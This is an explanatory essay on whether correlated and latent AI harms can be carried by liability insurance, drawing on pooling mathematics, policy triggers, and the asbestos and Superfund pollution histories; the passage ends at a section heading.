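# Whether latent and correlated AI harms can be insured, and what follows if they cannot

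## How liability insurance works and when a risk cannot be insured

Liability insurance pays what a person or company owes to others for harming them. A shop buys it in case a customer slips on a wet floor, and a manufacturer buys it in case a product injures someone. The insurer collects a fairly small, known premium from each of many customers and in return takes on the large, uncertain debts that a few of them will owe. Many businesses would struggle to operate without it, because their customers ask for proof of cover before signing a contract.

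Two kinds of harm have long been difficult for liability insurers. A latent harm becomes known only long after the act that caused it, as when a worker inhales dust and falls ill thirty years later. Correlated losses strike many policyholders together because they share a cause, as when one faulty program stops thousands of companies at once. Artificial intelligence could produce both, since many companies build on the same few AI models and nobody yet knows which of the effects on people will take years to show. American insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, state insurance commissioners had by April approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to do so. The insurers may be temporarily cautious, or private insurance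 may be unable to carry the risk. Telling which is true requires understanding how insurers carry risk in general.

### Pooling, premiums and capital

The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics gives an example in which 100,000 people each face a 1% chance of losing $100,000 this year. If each pays $1,000 into a fund, the fund holds $100 million, enough to cover the expected 1,000 losses. The actual number will vary, but it will reach 1,100 only about one year in a thousand. By the law of large numbers, the more independent risks a pool holds, the closer its average loss comes to the expected one.

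Costs are less predictable in a small pool. *Pooling and Insurance*, a set of university course notes, simulates five years in a pool of 100 people who each have a 1% chance of losing $10,000 each year. The expected cost per member is $100 a year, but the simulated costs were $100, $200, $0, $200 and $100.

Members of such a pool share whatever the losses turn out to be, and a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders) works on roughly that principle. A company with shareholders charges a fixed premium, and the shareholders cover any shortfall. To do so they put up capital, which is money beyond the premiums, and they expect a return on it. The premium therefore has several parts. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) lists the expected loss, the insurer's expenses, and a safety margin for two uncertainties. Losses fluctuate around their expected level (process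 risk), and the insurer may have estimated that level wrongly (parameter risk). Adding customers reduces process risk but not parameter risk, which is a large part of why latent harm is so hard to insure.

Regulation partly determines how much capital is enough. The European Union's Solvency II rules require insurers to hold enough capital to keep their chance of insolvency in any year at or below 0.5%, or one in 200. *The Unholy Trinity* (Kousky and Cooke, 2009), a study of catastrophe insurance, uses the same threshold, as does the worked example below.

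### Limits, exclusions and the two kinds of policy

In August 2016 USLI, a Pennsylvania insurer, sold a trucking company a year of cover for $650. The policy was a commercial general liability (CGL) policy, the standard American business policy for injury, property damage and certain other harms to third parties. USLI agreed to defend the company in court and to pay damages the company became legally obliged to pay, up to policy limits of $1 million for any one occurrence and $2 million in total. Once judgments and settlements use up the limit, the duty to defend also ends.

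Insurers alter a standard form with endorsements, which are attached forms that add, remove or change cover. More than half of the forms in this trucker's policy exclude something or narrow the cover. The policy excludes nuclear energy, certified acts of terrorism, pollution, asbestos, silica, lead and the disclosure of personal data. It also excludes road accidents, because truckers buy motor insurance separately.

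A limit protects the insurer against one very large claim but does little about accumulation, the total an insurer could owe across all its policies from one cause. Insurers cover that risk by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for their own losses. One common form pays when a single claim passes a set amount, and another pays when a year's total claims do. Lehrer (2010), in *Catastrophe Funds and Reinsurance FAQ*, notes that reinsurance changes who pays but not the amount of risk. That is true of any one disaster, but a reinsurer can pool risks more widely than any of its customers, for example by covering both Florida storms and Japanese earthquakes.

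Policies also differ in their trigger, the event that activates coverage. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during its term, whenever the claim arrives. The USLI policy requires that the injury happen "during the policy period" and that nobody in charge at the company knew of it beforehand. Slow harm counts as well as sudden harm, because an occurrence includes "continuous or repeated exposure" to the same harmful conditions, in the wording reproduced in Saylor Academy's *Commercial General Liability Policy and Commercial Umbrella Liability Policy*. The same textbook describes an occurrence policy as one that covers events within its term. Covering events within the term is the same as covering injuries within it when someone falls on a wet floor, but not when a disease develops over thirty years, and the asbestos lawsuits depended on this difference.

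A claims-made policy covers only claims that the injured person first makes during its term or during an extra reporting period that the insurer grants (PropertyCasualty360, 2013, 2014). The policy wording, reproduced in the 2014 article from this insurance trade publication, also requires that the injury happen no earlier than the policy's "Retroactive Date" and no later than the end of the policy. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the industry's standard forms, introduced this version in 1986. PropertyCasualty360's *History of the CGL Policy* (2017) traces it to insurers' doubts that they could profitably cover long exposure to silica or asbestos on an occurrence basis.

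A company might injure someone in 2026 who discovers the injury and sues only in 2041. If the company bought occurrence policies, its 2026 insurer pays the claim at 2041 prices, up to a limit fixed in 2026 money. If it bought claims-made policies, the 2026 insurer pays nothing unless an extended reporting period applies. The company instead needs a policy in force in 2041 with a retroactive date no later than the injury. By then, insurers may have seen the first lawsuits and stopped renewing, or moved the retroactive date past the injury, leaving the company to pay alone. Claims-made cover therefore moves the risk of a long delay onto the policyholder, or onto the victim if the policyholder has gone bankrupt by 2041.

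### When losses arrive together

Large losses alone seldom cause an insurance pool to fail. The Minneapolis Fed noted that insured losses from Hurricane Katrina, about $60 billion, were roughly half of what car insurers paid out in 2005. But Katrina's losses came from one storm, while car crashes happen separately, across the country and throughout the year, and insurers can adjust premiums to keep up with them.

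The difference has an exact expression. Take n policies whose yearly losses each have variance s² (the average squared distance from the expected loss; its square root is the standard deviation). Let r be the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for unrelated losses to 1 for losses that always come together. Then the variance of the average loss per policy is

s² [1/n + (1 − 1/n) r]

The formula follows from the variance of the total, which is the sum of n variances of s² and a covariance of rs² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of policies. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average. As n grows, the 1/n terms vanish and rs² remains, because adding customers averages out the losses particular to each one but not the losses from a cause they share. However many customers it has, a pool with correlation r never spreads risk better than 1/r independent policies would. At r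 = 0.25, that is four policies.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each policyholder has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, totaling $100 million. If the losses are independent, the number of claims has a standard deviation of about 10, and claims in a 1-in-200 year would total about $126 million. The insurer therefore needs about $26 million of capital beyond expected losses. If shareholders require an 8% annual return on that capital, this adds about $200 per policy, and the premium before expenses is about $10,200.

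Now suppose half of that 1% comes from a shared fault. The fault has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and when it happens it hits half the policyholders, though nobody knows beforehand which half. Ordinary causes now produce 50 expected claims, and the fault produces another 50 (1% of 5,000). Expected losses are still $100 million. But one year in a hundred now brings losses of about $5 billion, and the insurer must hold enough capital to cover them under the 1-in-200 standard. That capital is about $4.9 billion, 8% of it is $392 million, and the premium rises to about $49,000.

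| | All losses independent | Half the risk from a shared fault | Shared fault excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected losses | $100m | $100m | $50m |
| 1-in-200 year | $126m | about $5bn | $68m |
| Capital needed | $26m | about $4.9bn | $18m |
| Premium per policy, before expenses | $10,200 | $49,000 | $5,100 |

The right-hand column shows what the insurer can charge if it excludes the fault. Full cover would cost policyholders about $44,000 more than that, to insure an expected loss of $5,000. Most would probably choose the policy with the exclusion.

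The insurer probably wouldn't learn of this risk from past claims either. There is a 90% chance that the fault does not appear in ten years, and each of those years would show about 50 claims. An underwriter who set the price from that record would charge about $5,100 while still covering the fault, and would think the business was healthy.

The correlation between any two policyholders in this example is about 0.25, but an actuary could not work out the $5 billion loss from r alone. Putting r into the formula and assuming a bell curve would give a 1-in-200 year of about $1.4 billion. The formula gives the spread of the losses but not their shape, and here nearly all the danger is in one rare event. The solvency rule can also miss such an event. If the fault's yearly chance had been 0.4%, the 1-in-200 year would have been an ordinary bad year, and the rule would have required almost no capital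 against a $5 billion loss. Kousky and Cooke make the general point that a target of this kind gives an insurer no reason to care how large its losses are once they pass the threshold. Customers don't press insurers to limit these losses either, because state guarantee funds pay the claims of insurers that fail.

Reinsurance can solve part of this problem. If a reinsurer takes on ten such books of business, each exposed to an unrelated fault, two faults in one year are rarer than 1 in 200. Roughly the same $5 billion can then back 100,000 policies instead of 10,000, and the premium falls to about $13,600. If all ten books depend on the same fault, the reinsurer has only one very large book, and the premium returns to $49,000. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach the same result for AI agents built on one model. In their analysis, the shared model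 keeps the average loss in the worst cases from falling below a fixed level, however many agents there are. Their numbers are illustrative, but the structure of the result carries over.

An insurer that checks its policies two at a time can also miss correlation that becomes strong when many policies are combined. Kousky and Cooke compared flood insurance claims in randomly chosen pairs of US counties. The average correlation was 0.04, and 91% of the pairs had no statistically significant correlation. But the average correlation between the total claims of one group of 500 counties and another was 0.71.

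Kousky and Cooke then calculate how such a correlation affects the price. In their example, 10,000 homeowners each have a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss. To cover losses in all but the worst 1 in 200 years, premiums must be 1.26 times the expected loss if the homeowners' losses are independent, and over nine times if r is 0.1. A homeowner with $20,000 of wealth and a standard degree of caution stops buying at about twice the expected loss, so the market fails at the higher premium. This result is harsher than necessary because the calculation requires one year's premiums to supply the whole reserve. Kousky and Cooke acknowledge in a footnote that capital may be cheaper. If shareholders supply it at 8%, the premium is about 1.65 times the expected loss, and the same homeowner would buy less cover but still some. A modest correlation therefore makes insurance more expensive and reduces how much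 people buy, but it takes something like the shared fault above to make the market fail.

### Pricing today a loss that courts will settle decades later

An insurer with correlated losses at least knows their size by the end of the year, but claims for latent harm may take decades to arrive. Swiss Re (2014), one of the largest reinsurers, gives this "long tail" as the reason liability is hard to price.

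Delay alone does not harm an insurer, because it earns interest on the premium until it pays the claim. If an insurer expects both its investments and the cost of claims to grow by 4% a year, it can charge today's expected loss for a claim thirty years away. But if the cost of claims grows by 7%, the insurer will have only 43 cents for every dollar it owes. The bill also depends on what courts will by then hold companies responsible for and which illnesses doctors will have traced to which causes, and these are harder to forecast than cost growth. Baker (2004), in *Insuring Liability Risks*, calls this "liability developments risk" and treats it separately from the other difficulties of the long tail.

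Pooling does not reduce parameter risk, the risk that an insurer's estimates are wrong, because the same error can affect every policy. A ruling that doubles one award doubles the rest. If the insurer in the earlier example, with 10,000 independent policies, estimated a 1% chance of loss and the true chance is 2%, it will pay about $200 million, having prepared for $126 million. With 100,000 policies, the shortfall would be more than ten times as large. Parameter risk affects a book of business much as a shared fault does, but the error can also be repeated over time, as when an insurer sells the same occurrence policy for twenty years before the first lawsuit.

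Baker, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has since argued in *The shifting terrain of risk and uncertainty on the liability insurance field* that insurers very often cannot calculate their risks reliably except in hindsight, and that competition for premiums pushes them to cover those risks anyway. In *Uncertainty > Risk* (2021) he warns against taking too seriously the claim that some change in liability law will wreck insurance markets, because insurers have so many ways of handling uncertainty that they will most likely "continue to muddle through". If insurers had to be able to calculate a risk before covering it, they would sell very little, so being unable to calculate a risk cannot by itself make it uninsurable. But the industry could muddle through over decades and still leave a particular company unable to buy any cover for a few years.

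### Berliner's nine criteria

The usual test of whether insurers can cover a risk is a set of nine criteria that Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. Biener and colleagues arrange them in three groups.

| Group | Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Randomness of loss | Losses are independent of each other and predictable |
| | Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive it |
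| | Average loss per event | Moderate |
| | Loss exposure | Enough losses each year to learn from |
| | Information asymmetry | Moral hazard and adverse selection are not excessive |
| Market | Insurance premium | Covers the insurer's costs, and buyers can afford it |
| | Cover limits | High enough for buyers to accept |
| Societal | Public policy | The cover fits society's values |
| | Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover |

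Correlated losses violate the first criterion and often the second. Latent harm also violates the first, because it makes losses unpredictable, and the fourth, because insurers have no claims to learn from for years. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shortens the list to six criteria and makes independence a separate one, which is sensible because so much of the price depends on it.

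The fifth criterion covers two problems that arise because the buyer knows more than the insurer. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. For example, a company fully insured against its software failures has less reason to spend money on testing. Insurers limit this by leaving part of each loss with the customer, carrying out inspections, and refusing to pay for deliberate harm. The standard general liability form excludes injury that the policyholder "expected or intended".

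Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier customers to buy more insurance when the insurer cannot tell them apart from safer ones. Suppose half of a group of companies each have a 0.5% chance of a $1 million loss and the other half a 1.5% chance. An insurer that knows only the average risk charges each company $10,000. The safer companies, whose expected loss is $5,000, may decide to go without. If they do, the insurer loses money on the riskier companies that remain and raises the price to $15,000. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports a survey of 600 people who handle corporate insurance in six countries. Companies that used generative AI more, or had already suffered serious failures with it, wanted cover more, which Jia and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of adverse selection. They may be right, but heavy drivers also want more car insurance, and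 this causes no problem as long as the insurer can see their mileage and charge for it. Adverse selection arises when the insurer can't see the risk, and insurers do find it hard to check how a company runs its AI systems.

Scoring a risk on the nine criteria is a matter of judgment, as Jia and colleagues say of their own table, in which generative AI does badly on several. The assessment can also depend heavily on the available evidence, as Biener and colleagues' study of cyber risk shows. They searched a database of 22,075 operational losses and found 994 cyber cases, 16.8% of which were linked to a loss at another firm. They concluded that linked losses, scarce data and poor information hindered a healthy market, but that maximum losses looked manageable, partly because insurers cap what they pay. Their data ended in September 2009 and could not include disasters that had not yet happened.

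### Price, limits and terms

Failing one criterion rarely makes a risk uninsurable. *The Insurability of New Liability Risks* (2004) starts from the economist Walter Karten's remark that "insurability knows no basic formula". In practice, a risk can be insured if the lowest price an insurer will accept is below the highest price a buyer will pay, and both prices depend on the terms of the cover. In the worked example, full cover costs $49,000, and cover that excludes the shared fault costs $5,100. A third option is to cut the limit from $1 million to $100,000. The insurer's loss in a 1-in-200 year then falls from $5 billion to about $500 million, which an insurer of moderate size could carry. The premium falls to about $4,900, but each dollar of cover costs as much as before.

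CSIS writes that a growing number of insurers are securing the right to refuse to cover AI "at any price" or to cover only a fraction of what the customer needs. It treats both as withdrawal, and they may feel much alike to a company facing a billion-dollar lawsuit. But an insurer that sells a small amount of cover, unlike one that sells none, has money at stake, collects claims data, and can set conditions the customer must meet.

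A policy limit that covers most cases in full can still leave most of the money lost uninsured. Biener and colleagues observe that a $50 million limit would have covered 92% of their 994 cyber cases in full. But the average loss was $40.5 million, raised by a few very large cases, the largest of which was a $13.3 billion money-laundering case at the Bank of China. The quartiles they report imply that policies with the same limit would have paid at most about 37% of the money lost.

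## Asbestos and injuries that surfaced decades after the policies were sold

Forty-Eight Insulations put asbestos in its products from 1923 until 1970. In 1955 it began buying liability insurance from the Insurance Company of North America (INA), whose first policy would pay at most $100,000 for one injured person and $300,000 in total. By the summer of 1979, nine years after it stopped using asbestos and almost seven years after INA stopped insuring it, the company faced more than 1,370 lawsuits from people who had breathed asbestos dust. A federal appeals court had to decide which of the company's five successive insurers owed the money. These figures come from its decision, *Insurance Co. of North America v. Forty-Eight Insulations, Inc.* (6th Cir. 1980).

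Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat, and American builders, shipyards and factories used it widely until the early 1970s. People who inhale the fibers for years can develop asbestosis, lung scarring that makes breathing difficult, or cancers including mesothelioma. According to a 2005 RAND study of asbestos litigation, 20 to 40 years typically pass between first exposure and illness. An insurer that sold an occurrence policy in 1960 could not learn from its own claims whether it had charged the right price until the 1980s or 1990s.

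### From *Borel* to Johns-Manville

Doctors had linked asbestos to asbestosis by the 1930s, and workers' lawyers later produced evidence that several large manufacturers had known of the danger at that time and concealed it from their employees. But manufacturers had no clear legal duty to pay for the disease until *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), when the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held them strictly liable to an insulation worker they had failed to warn. The court also held that each manufacturer whose products had contributed to his illness owed him the whole award (joint and several liability). A worker who had handled ten brands of insulation no longer had to show how much harm each one had done.

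Keene, another insulation maker, faced more than 6,000 lawsuits by 1981. Owens-Illinois had sold a single asbestos product, Kaylo, for ten years ending in 1958, yet by 1991 it had settled 43,000 injury suits, had more than 90,000 pending and was receiving 1,700 more each month. Johns-Manville, until then the lead defendant, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. RAND estimates that by the end of that year defendants and insurers together had spent $549 million on asbestos suits, less than 1% of the roughly $70 billion they had spent by the end of 2002.

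RAND counted about 730,000 claimants through 2002. *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005), a summary of the study, reports that 42 cents of each dollar spent went to claimants, 31 cents to the defense, and 27 cents to the claimants' lawyers and expenses. By 2000, American insurers had paid $21.6 billion, about 40% of the total. RAND believed that foreign insurers had paid another $8 billion to $12 billion, more than half of it through the London market. That leaves roughly $20 billion to $24 billion paid by the defendants themselves.

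An insurer that relied on the best forecast of asbestos disease available in 1982 would probably still have set aside too little money. That year a team led by William Nicholson predicted about 229,000 deaths from asbestos cancers between 1985 and 2009. A year later, a team working under contract with Johns-Manville predicted about 40,000 cases. RAND checked Nicholson's figures for mesothelioma against cancer registry data for five years between 1977 and 1997 and found them between 10% too low and 20% too high. But the number of lawsuits still surprised everyone, which RAND attributes to a growing share of people with some sign of exposure deciding to sue. By the late 1990s, more than 90% of new claims were for conditions other than cancer, and many of those claimants could still carry on their daily lives normally.

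Estimates of the insurers' final bill have risen in the same way. AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' finances, raised its estimate of the American industry's ultimate asbestos losses from $75 billion to $85 billion in 2012, according to Insurance Journal (2012). It raised the estimate to $100 billion in 2016, citing better treatments and changing legal strategies among its reasons, according to Insurance Journal (2016). The figure has stayed there since, most recently in AM Best's *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline*, published in December 2025. New claims continue, and insurers recognized $1.5 billion of asbestos losses in 2024, the most in five years.

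### Which year's policy pays

Owens-Illinois bought liability insurance from Aetna from 1963 to 1977 and from a group of other insurers from 1977 to 1985. When the Kaylo suits began, Aetna argued that a disease should be covered by the policy in force when it appeared. More and more of the diseases were appearing after 1977, so Owens-Illinois turned to the later insurers. They replied that coverage depended on when the worker breathed the dust, which was before their policies began. If both arguments had been right, none of those 22 years of insurance would have covered the claim of a worker who inhaled Kaylo dust in 1955 and fell ill in 1980.

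The occurrence wording allowed both arguments because it required an injury during the policy period but did not define when a slow disease becomes an injury. Asbestos fibers start damaging tissue soon after they enter the lungs and continue for decades, and the damage may or may not lead to an illness that a doctor can detect.

In the Forty-Eight case, INA and three other insurers argued for the manifestation theory, under which injury occurs when the worker learns, or ought to know, that he is ill. In its favor, the rule gives each claim one date and one insurer, and it treats a slow disease like any other. The judges conceded that this was a good argument, because what counts as a disease is partly a matter of definition. A medical witness had testified that a tissue specialist would call the first scars asbestosis long before a physician could find anything wrong. But the witness also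 said that the date of diagnosis depends on when a man happens to see a doctor, and the judges found that a strange way to date an injury.

The Sixth Circuit therefore adopted the exposure theory, under which every policy in force while the worker was inhaling fibers must cover the claim. It relied partly on the rule that courts read ambiguous insurance contracts in the customer's favor. It also reasoned that coverage should follow the basis of the manufacturer's liability, which was a continuing failure to warn. If only the policies in force when a disease manifested had applied, a manufacturer would have paid premiums for years and then found that nobody would insure it once the diseases appeared.

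A year later another federal court went further. In *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), the D.C. Circuit's majority reasoned that companies buy liability insurance for certainty, which neither exposure alone nor manifestation alone would provide as a trigger for cover. If only exposure counted, a company that bought its first policy in 1961 would be uninsured for illnesses that appeared in 1965 but began with dust inhaled in 1950. By about 1976 it was common knowledge that heavy exposure often led to disease, and insurers had stopped selling adequate cover for it. If only manifestation counted, insurers could use what they had learned about past exposure to return the risk to Keene just before the claims arrived. The court concluded that inhalation, the fibers' later presence in the lungs and the appearance of disease all trigger cover, a rule lawyers call the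 continuous trigger.

This reasoning depends on what the policyholder could have known. The judges thought Keene could reasonably expect cover for any injury it was unaware of when it bought the policy. That expectation is harder to accept for companies that had suppressed evidence of the danger, and insurers can also invoke against them the exclusion for expected or intended injury. In the Owens-Illinois litigation, the lower courts still had to decide whether the company had expected its product to cause harm and whether it had properly disclosed the risk to its insurers.

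### Dividing the loss among the years

A continuous trigger can bring forty policies into play for one worker. Some of the insurers may no longer exist, and the manufacturer may have had no insurance in some years. The drafters of the standard policy foresaw the problem of sharing such losses. One of them later explained that they left out a formula because none seemed fair in every situation, so courts had to supply one.

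The Sixth Circuit divided each loss pro rata by years of exposure and treated Forty-Eight as its own insurer for the years before 1955. The judges found it illogical that a manufacturer with one year of cover in twenty should receive the same protection as one with twenty. The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view because the insurers had promised to pay "all sums" that Keene owed for a covered injury, and nothing in the contracts reduced that promise when part of the injury fell outside the policy period. Under the all sums rule, the manufacturer picks one triggered policy, and that insurer pays the whole award up to the limit and then seeks contributions from the others. Only one policy's limit applies to each injury. Judge Patricia Wald agreed with the rest of the decision but did not see why a company should expect its insurers to cover years when it had chosen to go without insurance.

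In *Owens-Illinois, Inc. v. United Insurance* (1994), New Jersey's highest court sided largely with Wald. It accepted the continuous trigger, but it found that the policy wording did not settle how to share the loss, so it considered incentives instead. Under all sums, a company that has bought a few years of cover has less reason to keep buying, so the court made companies bear a share for years when they chose to go uninsured. It weighted each year by the cover bought as well as by time. If a company had limits of $2 million a year for three years, $3 million a year for the next three and $4 million a year for the last three, those last three years would carry 12/27 of the loss. The court made an exception for years when nobody was selling the cover.

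Suppose a worker breathes one manufacturer's asbestos every year from 1965 to 1984. Doctors diagnose him in 2004, and a jury awards him $2 million. The manufacturer had no insurance for the first five years, bought a $2 million policy for each year from 1970 to 1984, and after 1984 could find only policies that excluded asbestos. The insurers' share depends on the rule the court applies.

| Rule | Years that count | Insurers pay | Manufacturer pays |
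|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestation | 2004 only | nothing | $2m |
| Continuous, pro rata | 1965–2004 (15 of 40 insured) | $0.75m | $1.25m |
| Exposure, pro rata | 1965–1984 (15 of 20 insured) | $1.5m | $0.5m |
| Continuous, pro rata, without years when cover was not on sale | 1965–1984 (15 of 20 insured) | $1.5m | $0.5m |
| Continuous, all sums | any one insured year | $2m | nothing |

With many workers the differences between the rules shrink, because the policies run out. If each policy pays at most $2 million in total, the fifteen policies hold $30 million. A hundred such workers would win $200 million. Under all sums, the policies pay the first 15 workers' awards in full. Under the continuous pro rata rule, each policy pays $50,000 toward every award and runs out after 40 workers. The insurers pay $30 million either way, and the manufacturer owes the other $170 million. But under all sums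 the manufacturer pays nothing until the sixteenth award, which may keep it in business longer. The New Jersey court made the same point, remarking that proration might simply spread partial cover over more cases. The manifestation rule is the exception, since under it the insurers of 1970 to 1984 would owe nothing however many workers sued.

Deductibles could matter as much as triggers. Most claims against Owens-Illinois were for less than $250,000, and its insurers argued that it had to pay the first $250,000 of each. That would have removed nearly all its cover even if no one disputed the dates. The courts instead treated the making and selling of Kaylo as a single occurrence with one deductible a year.

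Leaving out years when nobody sold cover can also weaken deterrence, because a company can keep making something that nobody will insure without reducing its old cover. The brake maker Bendix kept using asbestos until 2001, although by 1987 it could no longer buy insurance against asbestos claims. Its earlier insurers argued that Honeywell, which inherited its debts, should bear a share for those fourteen years because the company had chosen to keep selling the product. In 2018 New Jersey's Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Continental Insurance Company v. Honeywell International Inc* for people first exposed before the cover disappeared. In the company's favour, it could not have bought insurance at any price, and anyone first exposed after 1987 could claim only against the company. The same argument could arise over a business that keeps using an AI product after its insurers exclude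 AI.

### Exclusions, reserves and the rescue of Lloyd's

Insurers could change the terms of new policies but not of those already sold, so an exclusion written in 1981 did nothing about exposure in 1965. Judge Stapleton of the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit described policies worth $52 million that two insurers sold in 1981 and 1982 to AstenJohnson, which made asbestos felts for paper mills. Both excluded claims over asbestos exposure. By 1987 such exclusions were so widespread that manufacturers could no longer buy asbestos cover, and they remain standard enough to appear in the 2016 trucking policy described earlier. Insurers also introduced the claims-made form as part of a wider rewriting of the standard policy, which pollution did at least as much as asbestos to bring about.

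Insurers must set aside funds, called reserves, for the claims they still expect to pay on those old policies, including claims nobody has filed yet. When an insurer finds that its reserves are too small, it takes the difference out of current profits, so shareholders in 2024 bear losses on policies priced in 1965. At the end of 2024, American insurers held $14.5 billion in asbestos reserves, and AM Best estimated that they would need about $3 billion more.

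The long delay before claims arrived made the risk nearly impossible to price, but it also helped the industry survive by spreading payments over decades. A $100 billion loss in one year would have ruined many insurers. In the early 2010s they were paying about $2.5 billion a year in asbestos claims, which a large industry can cover from its income. In this sense the American insurers muddled through, as Baker would predict.

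Lloyd's of London came much closer to failing. At the time, wealthy individuals known as Names backed policies in the Lloyd's market with their own money. From the 1950s, its underwriters sold liability cover to American companies, in some cases with no upper limit. Asbestos claims on those policies arrived alongside large losses from natural disasters, and many Names faced financial ruin, according to The Independent. In September 1996, Lloyd's moved all its non-life business from 1992 and earlier into a new reinsurer, Equitas. The aim, according to FindLaw's *The Lloyd's Reconstruction And Renewal* (1998), was to end the lawsuits within the market and "draw a line" under the old losses.

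The transfer separated the old claims from new business, so that people could put money into Lloyd's without taking on debts from the 1950s, but it did not reduce the claims. For years outsiders doubted that Equitas had enough money to pay them. In 2007 National Indemnity, part of Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway, took over all of Equitas's liabilities and added $5.7 billion of cover, as Insurance Journal (2007) reported. In 2009, when some of the old policies were more than fifty years old, an English court approved their legal transfer from the Names to an Equitas company.

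### Who paid after the manufacturers failed

Manufacturers had no equivalent of Equitas, but bankruptcy stopped the lawsuits against Johns-Manville, and its reorganization created a trust to pay asbestos claims. Congress later amended the bankruptcy code, in section 524(g), to make such trusts easier to set up. A trust takes over a company's asbestos debts and pays claimants by fixed rules, while the reorganized company continues without those debts. Carroll and colleagues write that trusts may settle claims faster and at lower cost than courts, but pay only a fraction of a claim's agreed value. A worker with a $200,000 claim against a trust that pays 10% receives $20,000, and the family bears the rest of the loss unless another defendant covers it.

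A reorganization plan of this kind needs the votes of 75% of current claimants. People who will fall ill later cannot vote, although a court-appointed representative represents them. RAND described lawyers offering current claimants attractive settlements in exchange for supporting plans that would fix everyone else's payments far into the future. Most current claimants did not have cancer, so paying them could deplete the money before people with mesothelioma came forward. Earlier efforts to settle future claims through class actions had failed when the US Supreme Court rejected two such settlements, in 1997 and 1999.

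Each bankruptcy also raised costs for companies that were still solvent, because claimants' lawyers sought more money from them and looked for new defendants, as joint and several liability allowed. There were 19 asbestos bankruptcies in the 1980s, 17 in the 1990s and 36 between 2000 and the middle of 2004. By the end of 2002, claimants had named at least 8,400 companies and other organizations in 75 of the 83 industries in the government's classification, including food and textile businesses whose workers had never handled asbestos directly. Separate claims against a few manufacturers had become a correlated loss, and an insurer that had avoided those manufacturers could still owe money through its other customers.

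Congress considered replacing the lawsuits. Some bills would have limited compensation to people who met medical criteria, and others would have created a national fund paid for by defendants and insurers. The fund's sponsors had to decide how much money it needed and how much each company should contribute, which required the same forecast of future claims that insurers had failed to make. By 2005 members had introduced at least 15 reform bills, and none had become law.

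## Pollution and the liability insurance crisis of 1984 to 1986

Between late 1984 and 1986, American insurers raised prices and narrowed their terms for nearly every kind of business, including many with no connection to asbestos. They stopped selling liability cover to a few trades. Pollution cover came closest to disappearing and took the longest to return.

### Superfund and old waste sites

At Love Canal, New York, chemicals from buried waste seeped through the groundwater into people's basements. After several such cases, Congress passed a law in 1980, known as Superfund, that can require a dangerous waste site's present and past owners to pay for cleaning it up, along with the factories that produced the waste and the haulers that delivered it.

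Superfund liability is retroactive, according to *Superfund Liability* by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so it reaches waste that a company dumped before 1980. It is also strict, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that it followed normal industry practice. When nobody can separate the harm done by different companies, liability is joint and several, as in the asbestos suits. According to EPA, the government need only show that the site held waste of the same type as the defendant's, and does not have to trace a leak to a particular company's barrels.

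Suppose ten factories each sent a tenth of the waste to one dump, and the cleanup costs $30 million. If nine have since gone out of business, the remaining one can owe the full $30 million. An insurer that covered this factory in 1965 would have had to foresee a law passed fifteen years later, the state of the dump, and the failure of nine companies it did not insure. The law professor Kenneth Abraham, in *Making Sense of the Liability Insurance Crisis*, thought that if courts applied the same rules to injuries, the liability would very likely be uninsurable. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, estimated in *Issues Surrounding Insurance Availability* (1987) that the number of cleanup sites could grow to more than 4,000, at a cost of up to $80 billion.

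### "Sudden and accidental"

Companies facing these bills turned to their old general liability policies. From 1973 the standard form had excluded pollution unless the release was "sudden and accidental". According to GAO's *Liability Insurance* (1986), insurers said they had meant to cover a waste pond whose wall suddenly breaks, but not one that leaks for years. Policyholders replied that "sudden" can also mean unexpected, in which case the policy would cover any slow leak the company did not foresee.

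Many courts agreed with the policyholders. In 1982 a New Jersey court allowed cover for a local utilities authority that had acted deliberately but had not expected the damage. A ruling summarized in Environmental Law Reporter (1990) relied on industry documents suggesting that insurers had adopted the exclusion only to deny cover to intentional polluters. The court added that the long dispute over the phrase undermined the insurers' claim that its meaning was clear.

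Other judges objected that this reading made "sudden" redundant, since an accident is already unexpected. That argument won in Dimmitt, a Florida case involving a car dealer, after Judge Grimes changed his mind. According to Law Gazette, he wrote that a preference for insurers to bear such losses had perhaps subconsciously influenced his earlier view. Although the insurers had the better argument about the words and the policyholders the better one about their history, an underwriter in 1975 could not have known which argument a state's judges would prefer fifteen years later.

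In 1986 ISO dropped the "sudden and accidental" exception to the pollution exclusion in its standard form. PropertyCasualty360's *A discourse on the pollution exclusion* (2023) describes the resulting exclusion as nearly absolute. The new form also limited the total a policy would pay for all kinds of claims. The old form had limited the total only for injuries from products and completed work, and insurers feared a court might count every drink of contaminated water as a separate occurrence with its own limit.

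ISO's claims-made form, introduced at the same time, gave insurers another way to limit their liability for latent harm. In an example from GAO, a company exposes its workers to a cancer-causing chemical in 1986, and its insurer renews the policy for 1987 but excludes that chemical. The company keeps some free protection for the 1986 exposure. For a disease that appears later, though, it must report the exposure within 60 days of the policy's end, and the claim must be made within five years. Many cancers take longer than that to appear. The company can buy unlimited time for claims for up to twice its last annual premium, but a single year's limit must then cover all of them.

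### Leaving before the losses arrived

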